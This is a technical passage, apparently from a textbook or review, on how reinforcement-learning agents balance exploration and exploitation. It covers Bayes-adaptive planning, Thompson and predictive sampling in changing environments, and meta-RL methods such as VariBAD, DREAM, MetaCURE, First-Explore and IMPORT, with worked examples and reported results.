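The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process turns this decision into an exact calculation. It adds the agent's belief $b$ to the ordinary state $s$, so a car that is sure of the grip and a car that is unsure are in different states even at the same corner. Since the agent doesn't know its task $m$, it averages the dynamics and rewards over its belief:

$$P^+(s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_m b(m)\, P_m(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_m b(m)\, R_m(s, a) .$$

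After each step, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, the best expected total reward is

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \big[\, R^+(s, b, a) + \mathbb{E}\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0 .$$

Evidence can raise only the last term of this equation, and only if the new belief might lead to a better choice later. A policy that solves the equation, called Bayes-optimal, therefore explores exactly as much as later reward justifies, so it never explores on the last step.

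Practical agents have to approximate the exact solution, because computing it requires planning for every belief the agent might come to hold, which is feasible only for the smallest problems.

### Searching for a hidden goal

One shortcut is to act at random some of the time. The agent then doesn't have to maintain a belief about the environment, but it spends as many steps testing what it already knows as testing what it doesn't.

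Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from bandits to full decision processes. The agent draws one task from its belief and, for a period such as a whole episode, acts as if that guess were true. Then it updates the belief and draws again. This makes planning much easier because the agent plans for only one known task at a time.

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) compared these strategies on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner, and the goal is in an unknown cell some distance away. The reward is 1 for each step on the goal and -0.1 for every other step. After 15 steps the agent returns to the corner, but the goal stays in the same cell.

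A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells along an efficient route until it reaches the goal. From the second episode on, it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks one possible cell and takes the shortest path there. If the goal isn't there, it picks another cell, which may mean going back the way it came. It needs about six episodes to reach the same level of performance.

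A more basic weakness of posterior sampling is that it never goes out of its way to gather information. Suppose one cell held a sign showing the goal's position. An agent that already knew the position would have no reason to visit the sign. Posterior sampling always acts as if it knew, so it would read the sign only if it happened to pass by.

### How VariBAD learns to search

VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues introduced, trains a network to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. It uses the encoder design from the previous section, in which a recurrent network turns the history $\tau_{:t}$ into a belief $q(z \mid \tau_{:t})$ about a hidden description $z$ of the task. The encoder and a decoder train together to maximize

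$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\Vert\, q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

at many different times $t$. The first term is large when the decoder, given $z$ and the agent's actions, assigns a high probability to all the states and rewards of the trial up to its end at $H^+$. This includes steps that the encoder has not yet seen, so $z$ has to capture what the evidence implies about unvisited places. The second term discourages the belief from moving further than the new evidence warrants.

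The policy receives the state together with the mean and spread of this belief, and it trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the return of the whole trial. As with RL², training strengthens exploration because exploration raises later rewards. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they did not need to pass the policy's training signal to the encoder, so they trained the two separately, the policy on fresh data and the encoder on a larger store of past episodes.

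From the third episode on, VariBAD did as well on the grid as the agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier. VariBAD's decoder shows the agent's belief as a predicted chance of reward in each cell. This chance fell to zero in each cell the agent had visited, and the uncertainty nearly vanished once the agent found the goal. On four standard tests with simulated walking robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which works much like posterior sampling, began to do well in the third.

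All these tasks stayed fixed for the length of a trial, as VariBAD assumes. If the task can change, the planning equation still holds as long as the belief update allows for switches. But evidence then loses value as it ages, which affects whether it is worth collecting.

### How long an answer has to last

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untested action either always gives 1, with probability 0.3, or always gives 0. Trying it once reveals which, but yields only 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than the safe action. If the untested action turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each later step by choosing it. The test therefore adds 0.15 on average for each later step on which its result still holds. In a fixed environment, the test is worthwhile if at least two steps remain after it.

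Now let the environment redraw the untested action before each new step with probability $1-s$, and let the agent see when this happens. The answer still holds $k$ steps later with probability $s^k$, so over a long period the test pays if

$$0.15\,(s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.15\, s}{1-s} > 0.2 ,$$

which means that $s$ must exceed about 0.57.

| $s$ | Later steps for which the answer holds, on average | Expected gain from the answer | Gain minus the cost of the test |
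|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.85 | +2.65 |

When $s$ is below 0.57, the agent should not run the test. The test would still be perfectly reliable, but its answer would go out of date before the agent could use it to earn back the reward lost by testing.

When $s$ is high, the agent should test again after every redraw. With $s = 0.95$, it tests once every 20 steps on average and earns 0.63 per step in the long run. An agent that tests once, gets nothing and never tries the action again earns 0.50, although giving up would have been right in a fixed environment.

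If the agent cannot see the redraws, it keeps using the action after a good result, so it notices at once when the action turns bad. After a bad result, it plays safe and learns nothing more until it tests the action again. With $s = 0.95$, the probability that the action has become good $k$ steps after a failure is $0.3\,(1 - 0.95^k)$. The best policy plays safe for 12 steps and tests again on the 13th, when this probability is still only 15%. The test usually fails, but when it succeeds, the action stays good for 29 steps on average. This policy earns an average reward of 0.59 per step, about 0.04 less than if the agent could see the redraws.

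Such an agent never finishes learning. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 monograph, points out that limited memory can have the same effect even if the environment never changes, because an agent can use a fact later only if it still remembers it. In one of its examples, an agent predicts a stream of zeros and ones that flips with a fixed but unknown probability. An agent with enough memory can estimate this probability ever more precisely, but an agent with one bit of memory does best to remember only the latest symbol, so it cannot use a better estimate.

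Having more time to gather evidence can also lower the expected payoff. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) studies someone who observes a randomly changing process before making one final decision. If the process is already in its long-run pattern when observation begins, a longer observation period never lowers the expected payoff. If it isn't, a longer period can lower the payoff, for example because a state that was easy to guess at first becomes harder to guess over time.

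### Why Thompson sampling explores too much

Thompson sampling is the usual standard of comparison for fixed bandits, partly because it has strong guarantees there. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) proves regret bounds of the best possible order for a broad range of problems. But the method doesn't account for how long an answer will last. In the test-or-not example, it tries the untested action with probability 0.3 on each step until it has an answer, regardless of $s$. If the environment redraws the action at every step, Thompson sampling loses 0.06 per step forever. If $s = 0.95$, it takes the safe action for more than two steps on average before testing, when it should have tested immediately.

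*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows how large the loss can become with an example in which a player chooses between two coins and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Before each toss, there is a 99% chance that someone replaces the second coin with another from the bag. One toss shows which kind of coin it is, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next toss.

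The player should always toss the first coin and earn 99 cents per toss. Thompson sampling draws a guess for the second coin's bias, and nearly half the time that guess is 1. When it is, Thompson sampling tosses the second coin, because 1 is more than 0.99. It earns at most 75 cents per toss on average.

Thompson sampling does even worse with many short-lived coins. Suppose only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads, and the player can choose among a very large number of coins from it. At least one of the guesses is then almost always 1, and Thompson sampling almost always tosses a bad coin. It earns 2 cents or less, while the first coin still pays 99. Liu and colleagues prove that in such examples Thompson sampling can come as close as desired to the worst possible result while another policy comes equally close to the best.

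Sliding windows, discounting and change detection improve the agent's estimate of current conditions, but the agent still explores as if those conditions would last.

### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues call the missing consideration the durability of information, meaning how much a reward observed now reveals about later rewards. Their method, predictive sampling, keeps the form of Thompson sampling but draws a different kind of guess. At each step it does the following:

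1. It draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, $\hat R_{t+1:\infty}$, from the agent's belief.
2. It works out what reward to expect from each action now, given its past experience and supposing that this future were the real one. Call this estimate $\hat\theta_t$.
3. It chooses the action with the highest $\hat\theta_t$.

Even if the second coin's next toss lands heads in the sampled future, that gives almost no information about the current coin, because someone will probably have replaced it by then. The estimate stays near 0.5 and never reaches 0.99, so predictive sampling always tosses the first coin. If the coins never changed, the sampled future would reveal each coin's bias exactly, and predictive sampling would make the same choices as Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for all fixed bandits.

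Between these extremes, predictive sampling adjusts how much it explores to how long changes in payoffs last. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for bandits whose average payoffs drift, where a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is the share of an average payoff's deviation from its long-run level that remains after each step. For an untried action whose average payoff and noise both have a variance of 1, the variance of predictive sampling's guesses is 56% of that of Thompson sampling's when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.1$, it is only 0.5%, so predictive sampling hardly explores that action.

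In simulations with two such actions, predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling in all 15 combinations of $\gamma$ that the researchers tried. They also compared it with discounting, a sliding window and periodic restarts. In one test, one action's reward was higher on average but changed very quickly, and the other's was lower but changed slowly. The competing methods for changing environments often chose the slowly changing action, whether or not its reward was high at the time. Predictive sampling chose it less often, mainly when its reward was high, and earned the most reward overall. However, predictive sampling had an advantage because the researchers gave it the exact process by which the rewards changed, while they gave the competitors only a summary, such as the number of changes.

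The theoretical guarantee is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{2 K \sigma^2\, T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $\sigma$ measures the spread of the rewards, and $\Delta_t$ is the new information that the rewards at time $t$ carry about later ones. The comparison here is with a policy that knows all later rewards but not the current ones. In a fixed environment, the agent eventually runs out of things to learn, so the sum stays bounded and the regret per step shrinks to zero. If the environment redraws everything at each step, $\Delta_t$ is zero because nothing is worth learning. The bound is loose in between. For a pair of coins like those above, with the known coin at 0.9, it guarantees an advantage over Thompson sampling only if the replacement probability is above 0.85.

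Predictive sampling is still a shortcut and is not Bayes-optimal. A referee gave Liu and colleagues a counterexample in which an action's payoff is noise-free and changes at regular intervals. On most steps, predictive sampling explores such an action as often as Thompson sampling does, however short the intervals are. It also explores too much in the test-or-not example with hidden redraws. If the sampled future has the untested action paying 1 on the next step, the implied chance that it pays 1 now is $0.3 + 0.7s$, which is above 0.5 whenever $s$ is above 0.29. For any $s$ between 0.29 and 0.57, predictive sampling therefore tests on the first step with probability 0.3, although no test is worthwhile.

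The method also needs a full probability model of how rewards change, and sampling from it may take a lot of computation. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) notes that predictive sampling does not scale efficiently and offers a version that uses neural networks.

### Which changes matter

Many changes in an environment don't affect what the agent should do. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, give the example of a company that compares two versions of a website. Shocks to user behaviour move the results of both versions up and down together, while the difference between them changes slowly. In their simulation, the better version changed only five times in 1,000 periods, although both results varied widely. The speed of the shared fluctuations barely affected Thompson sampling's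 performance.

Min and Russo prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ measures how unpredictably the identity of the best action changes. This partly defends it, since the best action is stable in many environments that seem to change a lot. The bound does not help with the two coins, because the better coin is chosen almost independently and evenly at random at each step. There the bound allows a regret of about 0.83 per toss, when the most anyone can win is 1.

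For such cases, Min and Russo recommend a simpler target than the best action at every moment, such as the best sequence with only a few switches or the action with the best long-run average. They call this satisficing. Thompson sampling aimed at the action with the best long-run average would always toss the first coin. The designer has to choose a suitable target, whereas predictive sampling adjusts to durability without one. Min and Russo say that their framework cannot be used to analyse predictive sampling, so the two lines of theory do not yet allow a direct comparison.

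### Learning about the next regime

An action that is never worth taking for its own reward can still reveal how rewards will change. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, test this with six arms over 100 rounds. In the first half, one of the first five arms yields an average reward of 0.9 and the other four yield 0.4. The sixth yields between 0.14 and 0.86, so it is never the best, but its exact reward shows which arm will yield 3 in the second half, when the others yield 0.5. Pulling the sixth arm loses about 0.4 on average compared with pulling the best arm, while a single wrong pull after the change loses 2.5.

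Thompson sampling does not seek out the sixth arm, for the same reason that posterior sampling does not seek out a sign. Predictive sampling would probably miss the sixth arm too, because the future it samples reveals which arm is best in the current regime, and the sixth arm's payoff is always lower than that arm's. Predictive sampling reduces exploration that would not be worthwhile, but it does not make the agent seek out informative actions that are never the best choice.

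Song and colleagues instead add an explicit reward for information about which arms will be best in the future. Their method, FIDS, chooses the probabilities $\pi_t(a)$ of pulling each arm to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a)\, \mathbb{E}_t[R_{t,a}] + \sigma \sqrt{2K \sum_a \pi_t(a)\, I_t\big(A^\star_{t+1:n};\, R_{t,a}\big)} ,$$

where $I_t$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the best arms $A^\star$ in all later rounds up to the last, $n$. FIDS had higher regret than the other methods in the first half, because it spent some pulls on the sixth arm, but almost none after the change. In another example, the environment redraws all payoffs in every round, so nothing that the agent learns can help later. The information term is then zero, and FIDS simply takes the arm with the higher average. It earns 0.35 per round, compared with 0.325 for Thompson sampling.

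FIDS can also explore too much, because its bonus depends on the amount of information, not on the reward at stake. In the test-or-not example with hidden redraws and $s = 0.5$, the formula (with $\sigma = 0.5$) gives a 75% chance of testing on the first step, even though the Bayes-optimal policy never tests. The general regret bound for FIDS is also twice as large as the one for Thompson sampling.

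A bonus for information makes more sense when the agent's goals may change. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that seeking information increases regret when the reward function is fixed. When an adversary sets new goals after seeing the agent's data, however, seeking information has an advantage over methods that track only uncertainty about the value of each fixed goal. What the agent learned about the environment can then help with a goal it did not have at the time.

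Exact FIDS requires a known model of the changes, so Song and colleagues also trained a transformer to estimate the two parts of the formula from recorded data. They tested it on three arms, where the third arm's payoff in every odd round revealed the best arm in the next round. The trained agent learned to pull the third arm first and then the best one. Agents trained to explore only to find the current best arm never did this. The transformer looked no more than five rounds ahead, because the number of possible sequences of best arms grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Its training data also had to include the rewards that unpulled arms would have given, which are usually available only in a simulator.

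## How can experimentation be trained into an agent?

RL² and VariBAD do not explicitly reward agents for gathering information, so agents learn to explore only if the information they gather early raises their later rewards. At the start of training it does not, because the agents have not yet learned how to use it.

### Why exploration gets no credit

In the test-or-not example, a safe action always gives 0.5, and an untested action gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Suppose that nothing changes and that a half-trained agent tests the action on its first step. On each of the next ten steps, it has probability $q$ of picking the action that the test showed to be better. At $q = 0.5$, it ignores the result.

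| $q$ | Average total if the agent tests | Total if it always plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Testing is the better plan only if $q$ is above 0.74. Below that, testing lowers the total, so training makes the agent test less often. The agent then has few test results to practise on, so $q$ stays low.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in training an agent to explore. A robot chef has no reason to search for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. In their simplest example, one action in the first episode reveals which action will give a reward in the second. An RL² agent initially gives the revealing action a low value because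 it can't yet use the information, so it takes that action only by accident. If there are eight actions and the agent chooses at random one time in ten, this happens about once in 80 trials.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, demonstrated the problem with a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0, but the best of them is usually better than the sure arm. Four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the sure arm, for a total reward of 50 each over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling got 123. When Norman and Clune cut the sure arm's reward to 0, RL² explored normally and did well, even though less reward was available.

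This helps explain why RL² and VariBAD searched so well in mazes and grids, where every step spent away from the goal brought about the same penalty, so searching was no worse than standing still. The difficulty arises when the agent has to give up an available reward in order to search.

### Free exploration episodes

One remedy is to ignore the rewards from the first few episodes of a trial. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did this to RL² and called the result E-RL². The return that trains the action at step $i$ is

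$$R_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_j ,$$

where $\chi_j$ is 0 if step $j$ belongs to an exploration episode and 1 otherwise. The network still receives the early rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them where the good squares are.

Stadie and colleagues built a test called Krazy World, a grid with eight types of square. Some give a reward, some kill the agent, and others make it slide, block its way or restore its energy. The meaning of the colours and the effect of the controls vary from world to world. On 64 new worlds, E-RL² achieved the best final score, though its results varied most early in training. Plain RL² did poorly because it tended to find one rewarding square and then stop exploring. E-RL² also solved many mazes of 20 by 20 squares, while RL² solved only a few.

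The same paper introduces E-MAML, which restores a term that MAML leaves out and that gives actions credit for collecting useful data. E-MAML learned faster than MAML in Krazy World but ended with a similar score. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later analysis found that E-MAML explores better than MAML but has trouble crediting individual actions. The extra term gives every action in an exploration episode the same credit, regardless of which ones produced the useful evidence.

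Beck and colleagues point out that ignoring early rewards makes feedback sparser but can help when immediate rewards keep the agent from exploring. However, it only removes the reward lost during the test. In the example above, the agent no longer loses 0.2 by testing, but testing still raises later rewards only if $q$ exceeds 0.70. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues found the same weakness in practice, with E-RL² doing no better on several of their tasks than the best policy that doesn't explore.

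### Paying the agent for information

Another remedy is to reward the agent as soon as it learns something, whether or not it can use it yet. MetaCURE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, trains an exploration policy to maximize the mutual information between its experience $c$ and the identity $\kappa$ of the task:

$$I(c; \kappa) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{p(c \mid \kappa)}{p(c)} \right].$$

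This is large when the experience would have been much more likely in the actual task than in an average one. The objective splits into a reward for each step:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \log p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid \kappa, s_t, a_t) - \log p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid c_{:t}, a_t) .$$

MetaCURE uses two networks to predict what will happen next, one that is given the task's identity and one that is given only the agent's history. The reward is high when the first predicts the outcome well and the second doesn't, because the outcome then contains information about the task that the history didn't. In practice, MetaCURE compares the squared errors of the two predictions instead of computing probabilities.

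In the test-or-not example, the informed network always predicts the result with certainty. The other network gives a probability of 0.3 to a good result and 0.7 to a bad one, so the agent receives a reward of $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$ or $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$, which averages 0.61. The agent receives this reward on the first step, regardless of $q$. Testing the action again earns no reward, because both networks then predict the result with certainty.

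The subtraction also protects the agent from noise. A simpler method rewards an agent for any outcome it fails to predict, which can keep it watching something random, such as television static, forever. MetaCURE's informed network can't predict the static either, so the two errors cancel. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a navigation task with a noisy region. Late in training, the informed network's error there averaged 1.312, but the exploration reward was close to zero, at −0.006.

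MetaCURE rewards one policy for gathering information about the task and trains a separate policy to use that information to earn ordinary rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared MetaCURE with eight other methods on six control tasks, mostly with simulated robots, where the agent received a reward only near its goal. MetaCURE did best by a wide margin. When a two-legged robot had to find an unknown target speed, it tried the possible speeds in its first episode and adopted the right one in its second. PEARL, which explores by posterior sampling, tried roughly one speed per episode. MetaCURE's performance collapsed without the information reward.

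These comparisons counted only the final episode, so exploring in earlier episodes did not lower an agent's score. The method also rewards the agent for learning anything that identifies the task, even if it doesn't help the agent complete it. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would get as much reward for learning the colour of the walls as for learning where the knives are, if it were equally uncertain about both. FIDS has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues do add some ordinary reward when training the exploration policy, which improved results on at least one task.

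### Learning to use information first

DREAM, the method of Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, breaks the circle by teaching the agent to use information before it can find any. Every training task has a number $\mu$, which designers can easily supply. An encoder turns this number into a short description $z$, and a task policy learns to act on it. Together, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ V(z; \mu) \big] - \lambda\, I(z; \mu) ,$$

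where $V$ is the return in task $\mu$ when the policy acts on $z$. The second term penalizes every piece of information about the task that $z$ contains, so only information that raises the return is worth keeping. For a robot chef, $z$ would come to contain the places of the ingredients but not the colour of the walls.

A second policy learns to explore. Its reward for each step is the amount by which the step improves a guess $q$ about $z$, less a small charge $c$ for time:

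$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[ \log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})} \right] - c .$$

In a new task, $\mu$ is meaningless, so the agent explores for one episode, guesses $z$ from what it has observed, and passes the guess to the task policy. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and flexible enough networks, this division performs as well as the best possible joint training. They also prove that, in a simple class of problems, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the exploration episode.

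One test of DREAM used a grid where four coloured buses led to four possible goals, with destinations that changed from task to task. Grey buses led nowhere useful. DREAM rode each coloured bus once and ignored the grey ones, but without the penalty on $z$, it wasted its exploration episode on the grey buses. If the grid contained a map, DREAM went to read it. In a cooking task with three fridges, it looked into each fridge and then fetched the right ingredients, and its return was 3.8 times that of E-RL². The cooking task tested generalization only weakly, because the researchers held out just one of 64 possible kitchens.

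The hardest test used camera images. A sign behind a barrier showed which colour of object to collect, and collecting the wrong object lost the agent 1 point. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The agents with joint training avoided all the objects and scored about 0.

DREAM doesn't always work so well. *MAMBA* (2024), which introduces a method that learns a model of its environment, tested DREAM on a grid of connected rooms. DREAM found no useful policy and its rewards stayed negative, while four other methods, including VariBAD, earned more than 100. Poorly chosen training settings may explain DREAM's failure.

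### First-Explore

Norman and Clune also train separate policies, but without task numbers. After every exploration episode in training, the other policy uses everything observed so far to try to get as much reward as it can in an episode of its own. If this attempt beats all earlier ones in the trial, the network learns to imitate the exploration that preceded it, regardless of how much reward that exploration collected. If the attempt at least matches the earlier best, the network learns to imitate the attempt itself.

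The two policies can therefore improve in turns. At first, exploration is random, and the second policy learns to use whatever turns up. Once it can do that a little, better exploration improves its attempts. After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward, including the losses from exploring.

The table shows average total rewards. "Treasure rooms" is a grid with invisible items worth between −4 and 2. Entering an unknown item's square loses 1 on average. Only a third of the items are worth returning to, and these give an average of 1 per episode, so an agent with perfect memory needs more than three later episodes to gain more than it lost. In the ray maze, each of three visible locations gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −1.

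| Method | Bandit with a sure arm | Treasure rooms | Ray maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | | |

HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states to VariBAD, and the bonus fades during training. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which is safe but earns nothing. The best possible score in the maze is at most 0.64. These are the most convincing results for separate training, because the scores include what the agent lost by exploring.

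First-Explore scores each exploration episode by the result of the next attempt, so a step that only makes a later experiment possible isn't rewarded. Norman and Clune also warn that ignoring negative rewards during exploration could be dangerous outside a simulator, and suggest penalizing unsafe actions.

### When the answer expires

E-RL², MetaCURE, DREAM and First-Explore all train and test with rules that stay fixed for the whole trial. Their plan of exploring first and using the results afterwards depends on this. Suppose a DREAM-like agent tests the uncertain action, finds that it gives 1 and keeps choosing it. If the environment redraws the action with probability 0.05 before each step, without the agent seeing it, then $k$ steps later the action is still good, or good again, with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95^k$. From the 25th step on, this is below 0.5, so the agent would do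 better with the safe action. In the long run it earns an average of 0.3 per step, whereas an agent that never explored earns 0.5. DREAM's task policy can't correct the error, because it relies on a description from the exploration episode and keeps no memory of its own. First-Explore's second policy can at least react to what happens in its current episode, but the agent never returns to exploring.

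Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, do test agents on rules that change at random steps within an episode. Their method, IMPORT, trains two policies side by side. The informed policy $\pi_\mu$ receives the true description $\mu_t$ of the current task. The other, $\pi_H$, has only its history, and it is the one that the researchers later put to use. Both turn their input into a short code, and the same network layers then choose the action from the code. Training maximizes

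$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\mu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\Big[\sum_t \big\lVert f_\mu(\mu_t) - f_H(\tau_t) \big\rVert^2\Big] ,$$

where $f_\mu(\mu_t)$ is the informed policy's code and $f_H(\tau_t)$ is the code based on history. The last term pulls the second towards the first. The informed policy learns quickly because nothing is hidden from it, so the shared layers soon know how to act on a correct code. In terms of the first example, this raises $q$ early in training.

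The table shows average rewards over three training runs. In the bandits, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability at most 0.1. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole for up to 100 steps while properties such as its weight change. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and scores nearer zero are better. "Task inference" is a recurrent network that also learns to predict the task description.

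| Problem | Chance of a change at each step | Recurrent network | Task inference | Thompson sampling | IMPORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms | 5% | 73.4 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 73.1 |
| Bandit, 10 arms | 5% | 54.2 | 58.8 | 41.4 | 61.4 |
| Bandit, 20 arms | 5% | 30.5 | 32.2 | 20.6 | 42.3 |
| CartPole | 5% | 73.6 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 93.4 |
| CartPole | 10% | 76.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 97.2 |
| Acrobot | 5% | −459.0 | −223.6 | −190.4 | −101.7 |

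IMPORT has a clear lead except with five arms. However, the untrained rule UCB came second with 20 arms, with a score of 37.6. When the good arm paid out only half the time, UCB scored 15.6 with 20 arms and IMPORT scored 14.5, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These results show that an agent can learn to keep adapting as the rules change, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn to experiment. An agent in CartPole or Acrobot learns about the changes just by moving. In the bandits, the agent has to search only after its arm has stopped giving rewards, when it gives up little reward by trying others. Kamienny and colleagues also used mazes in which the agent must take a detour to read a sign showing the goal's location, but the goal did not move during an episode.

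The informed policy can't teach the agent to look for information, because that policy never needs any. The agent has to discover the detour to the sign through ordinary rewards, so part of the credit problem remains. IMPORT learned faster than its competitors in Kamienny and colleagues' own mazes, but in the harder tests of Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, its agent ignored the map, the useful buses and the sign. In the cooking task, the agent succeeded only when it received the task number.

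### Do trained agents choose good experiments?

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest test of deliberate experimentation. The agents had to work out which variables in a small system affect which others. Researchers cite the paper for the claim that meta-trained agents experiment effectively.

Each system has five variables. The weight from one variable to another is 1 or −1 if there is an arrow between them, and 0 if there is none. A variable without incoming arrows takes a random value close to 0. Any other variable equals the weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus a little noise. Because the arrows run in one direction only, there are ten possible arrows and $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible systems. One variable without incoming arrows is always hidden.

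An episode has five steps:

1. In each of the first four steps, the agent selects one of the four visible variables and observes the values of all four. What selecting a variable does depends on the experimental condition.
2. In the fifth step, the environment sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent picks a variable and receives its value as the reward.

The agent was a recurrent network trained in the same way as RL². The first four steps carried no reward, except for a penalty of 10 for the wrong type of action. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the agent on 408 systems that differed from all the training systems even after relabelling the variables. They trained eight copies of each agent.

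In the observational condition, agents can't change any variables. Some receive random samples, while others select a variable and receive a sample in which it happens to equal 5. In the interventional condition, the agent sets the selected variable to 5, so its usual causes no longer affect it.

The difference matters when a hidden variable $A$ affects both $B$ and $C$. Suppose that $B$ equals $A$ plus noise and $C$ equals $-A$ plus noise, where $A$ and both noise terms have mean 0 and the same variance. If the agent observes that $B$ is 5, then $A$ is probably about 2.5 and $C$ about −2.5, so $B$ seems to lower $C$. But if the agent sets $B$ to 5, $A$ doesn't change and $C$ stays near 0. An agent that relied on the correlation would expect $C$ to be about 2.5 in the final step, when the environment sets $B$ to −5, so it would pick $C$ and get about 0.

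In the counterfactual condition, the agent also sets variables, but the random noise in the final step is the same as in the step before. The agent has to determine which variable would have been highest in the previous step if the environment had set a different one to −5. To do this, it has to work out the noise from what it has just observed.

Picking a variable at random gives an average reward of −1.25, and avoiding only the one at −5 gives about 0. Dasgupta and colleagues show the trained agents' averages in charts and report how reliable the differences between them are:

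| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent that selects observations, against the best possible use of correlations alone | Agent better ($p = 0.00006$), but only when the variable set to −5 has a cause |
| Agent that intervenes, against agent that selects observations | Slightly better overall ($p = 0.06$), clearly better when a hidden variable misleads ($p = 0.00001$) |
| Counterfactual agent, against agent that intervenes | Better ($p = 0.00002$), but only when several variables tie for the highest expected value |

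The advantages appear where causal reasoning should make a difference and not elsewhere, which is good evidence that the agents learned to interpret experiments.

To test whether the agents had also learned to design experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues compared agents that chose their own interventions with agents that had to intervene on random variables. The agents that chose did significantly better in all three conditions, and again in the interventional condition with six variables and with nonlinear effects.

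But random choice is easy to beat here. An agent has four steps and only needs to set each of the four visible variables once, and the noise is so small that repeats add almost nothing. A random chooser sets all four variables only 9% of the time, and 2.7 of them on average. An agent could do better by setting the variables in a fixed order, without using any result to guide the next choice. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't compare their agents with this fixed-order strategy.

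Experimenting also carried no penalty, and the agent didn't have to decide whether to experiment or when to stop. Each system stayed the same for the whole episode. The study therefore supports the claim that meta-training can teach agents to run useful experiments and draw sound conclusions from them, but not that agents can tell when an experiment is worth running or when to repeat one.

### The Adaptive Agent

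DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) adapts through memory, as RL² does, but uses much larger networks and far more varied tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with goals and sometimes other players. Each world has "production rules", which turn some objects into others, for example when two objects touch. The agent may have to discover a rule by bringing objects together. The world resets after each episode, but the agent keeps its memory, so in the second episode it can use what it discovered in the first.

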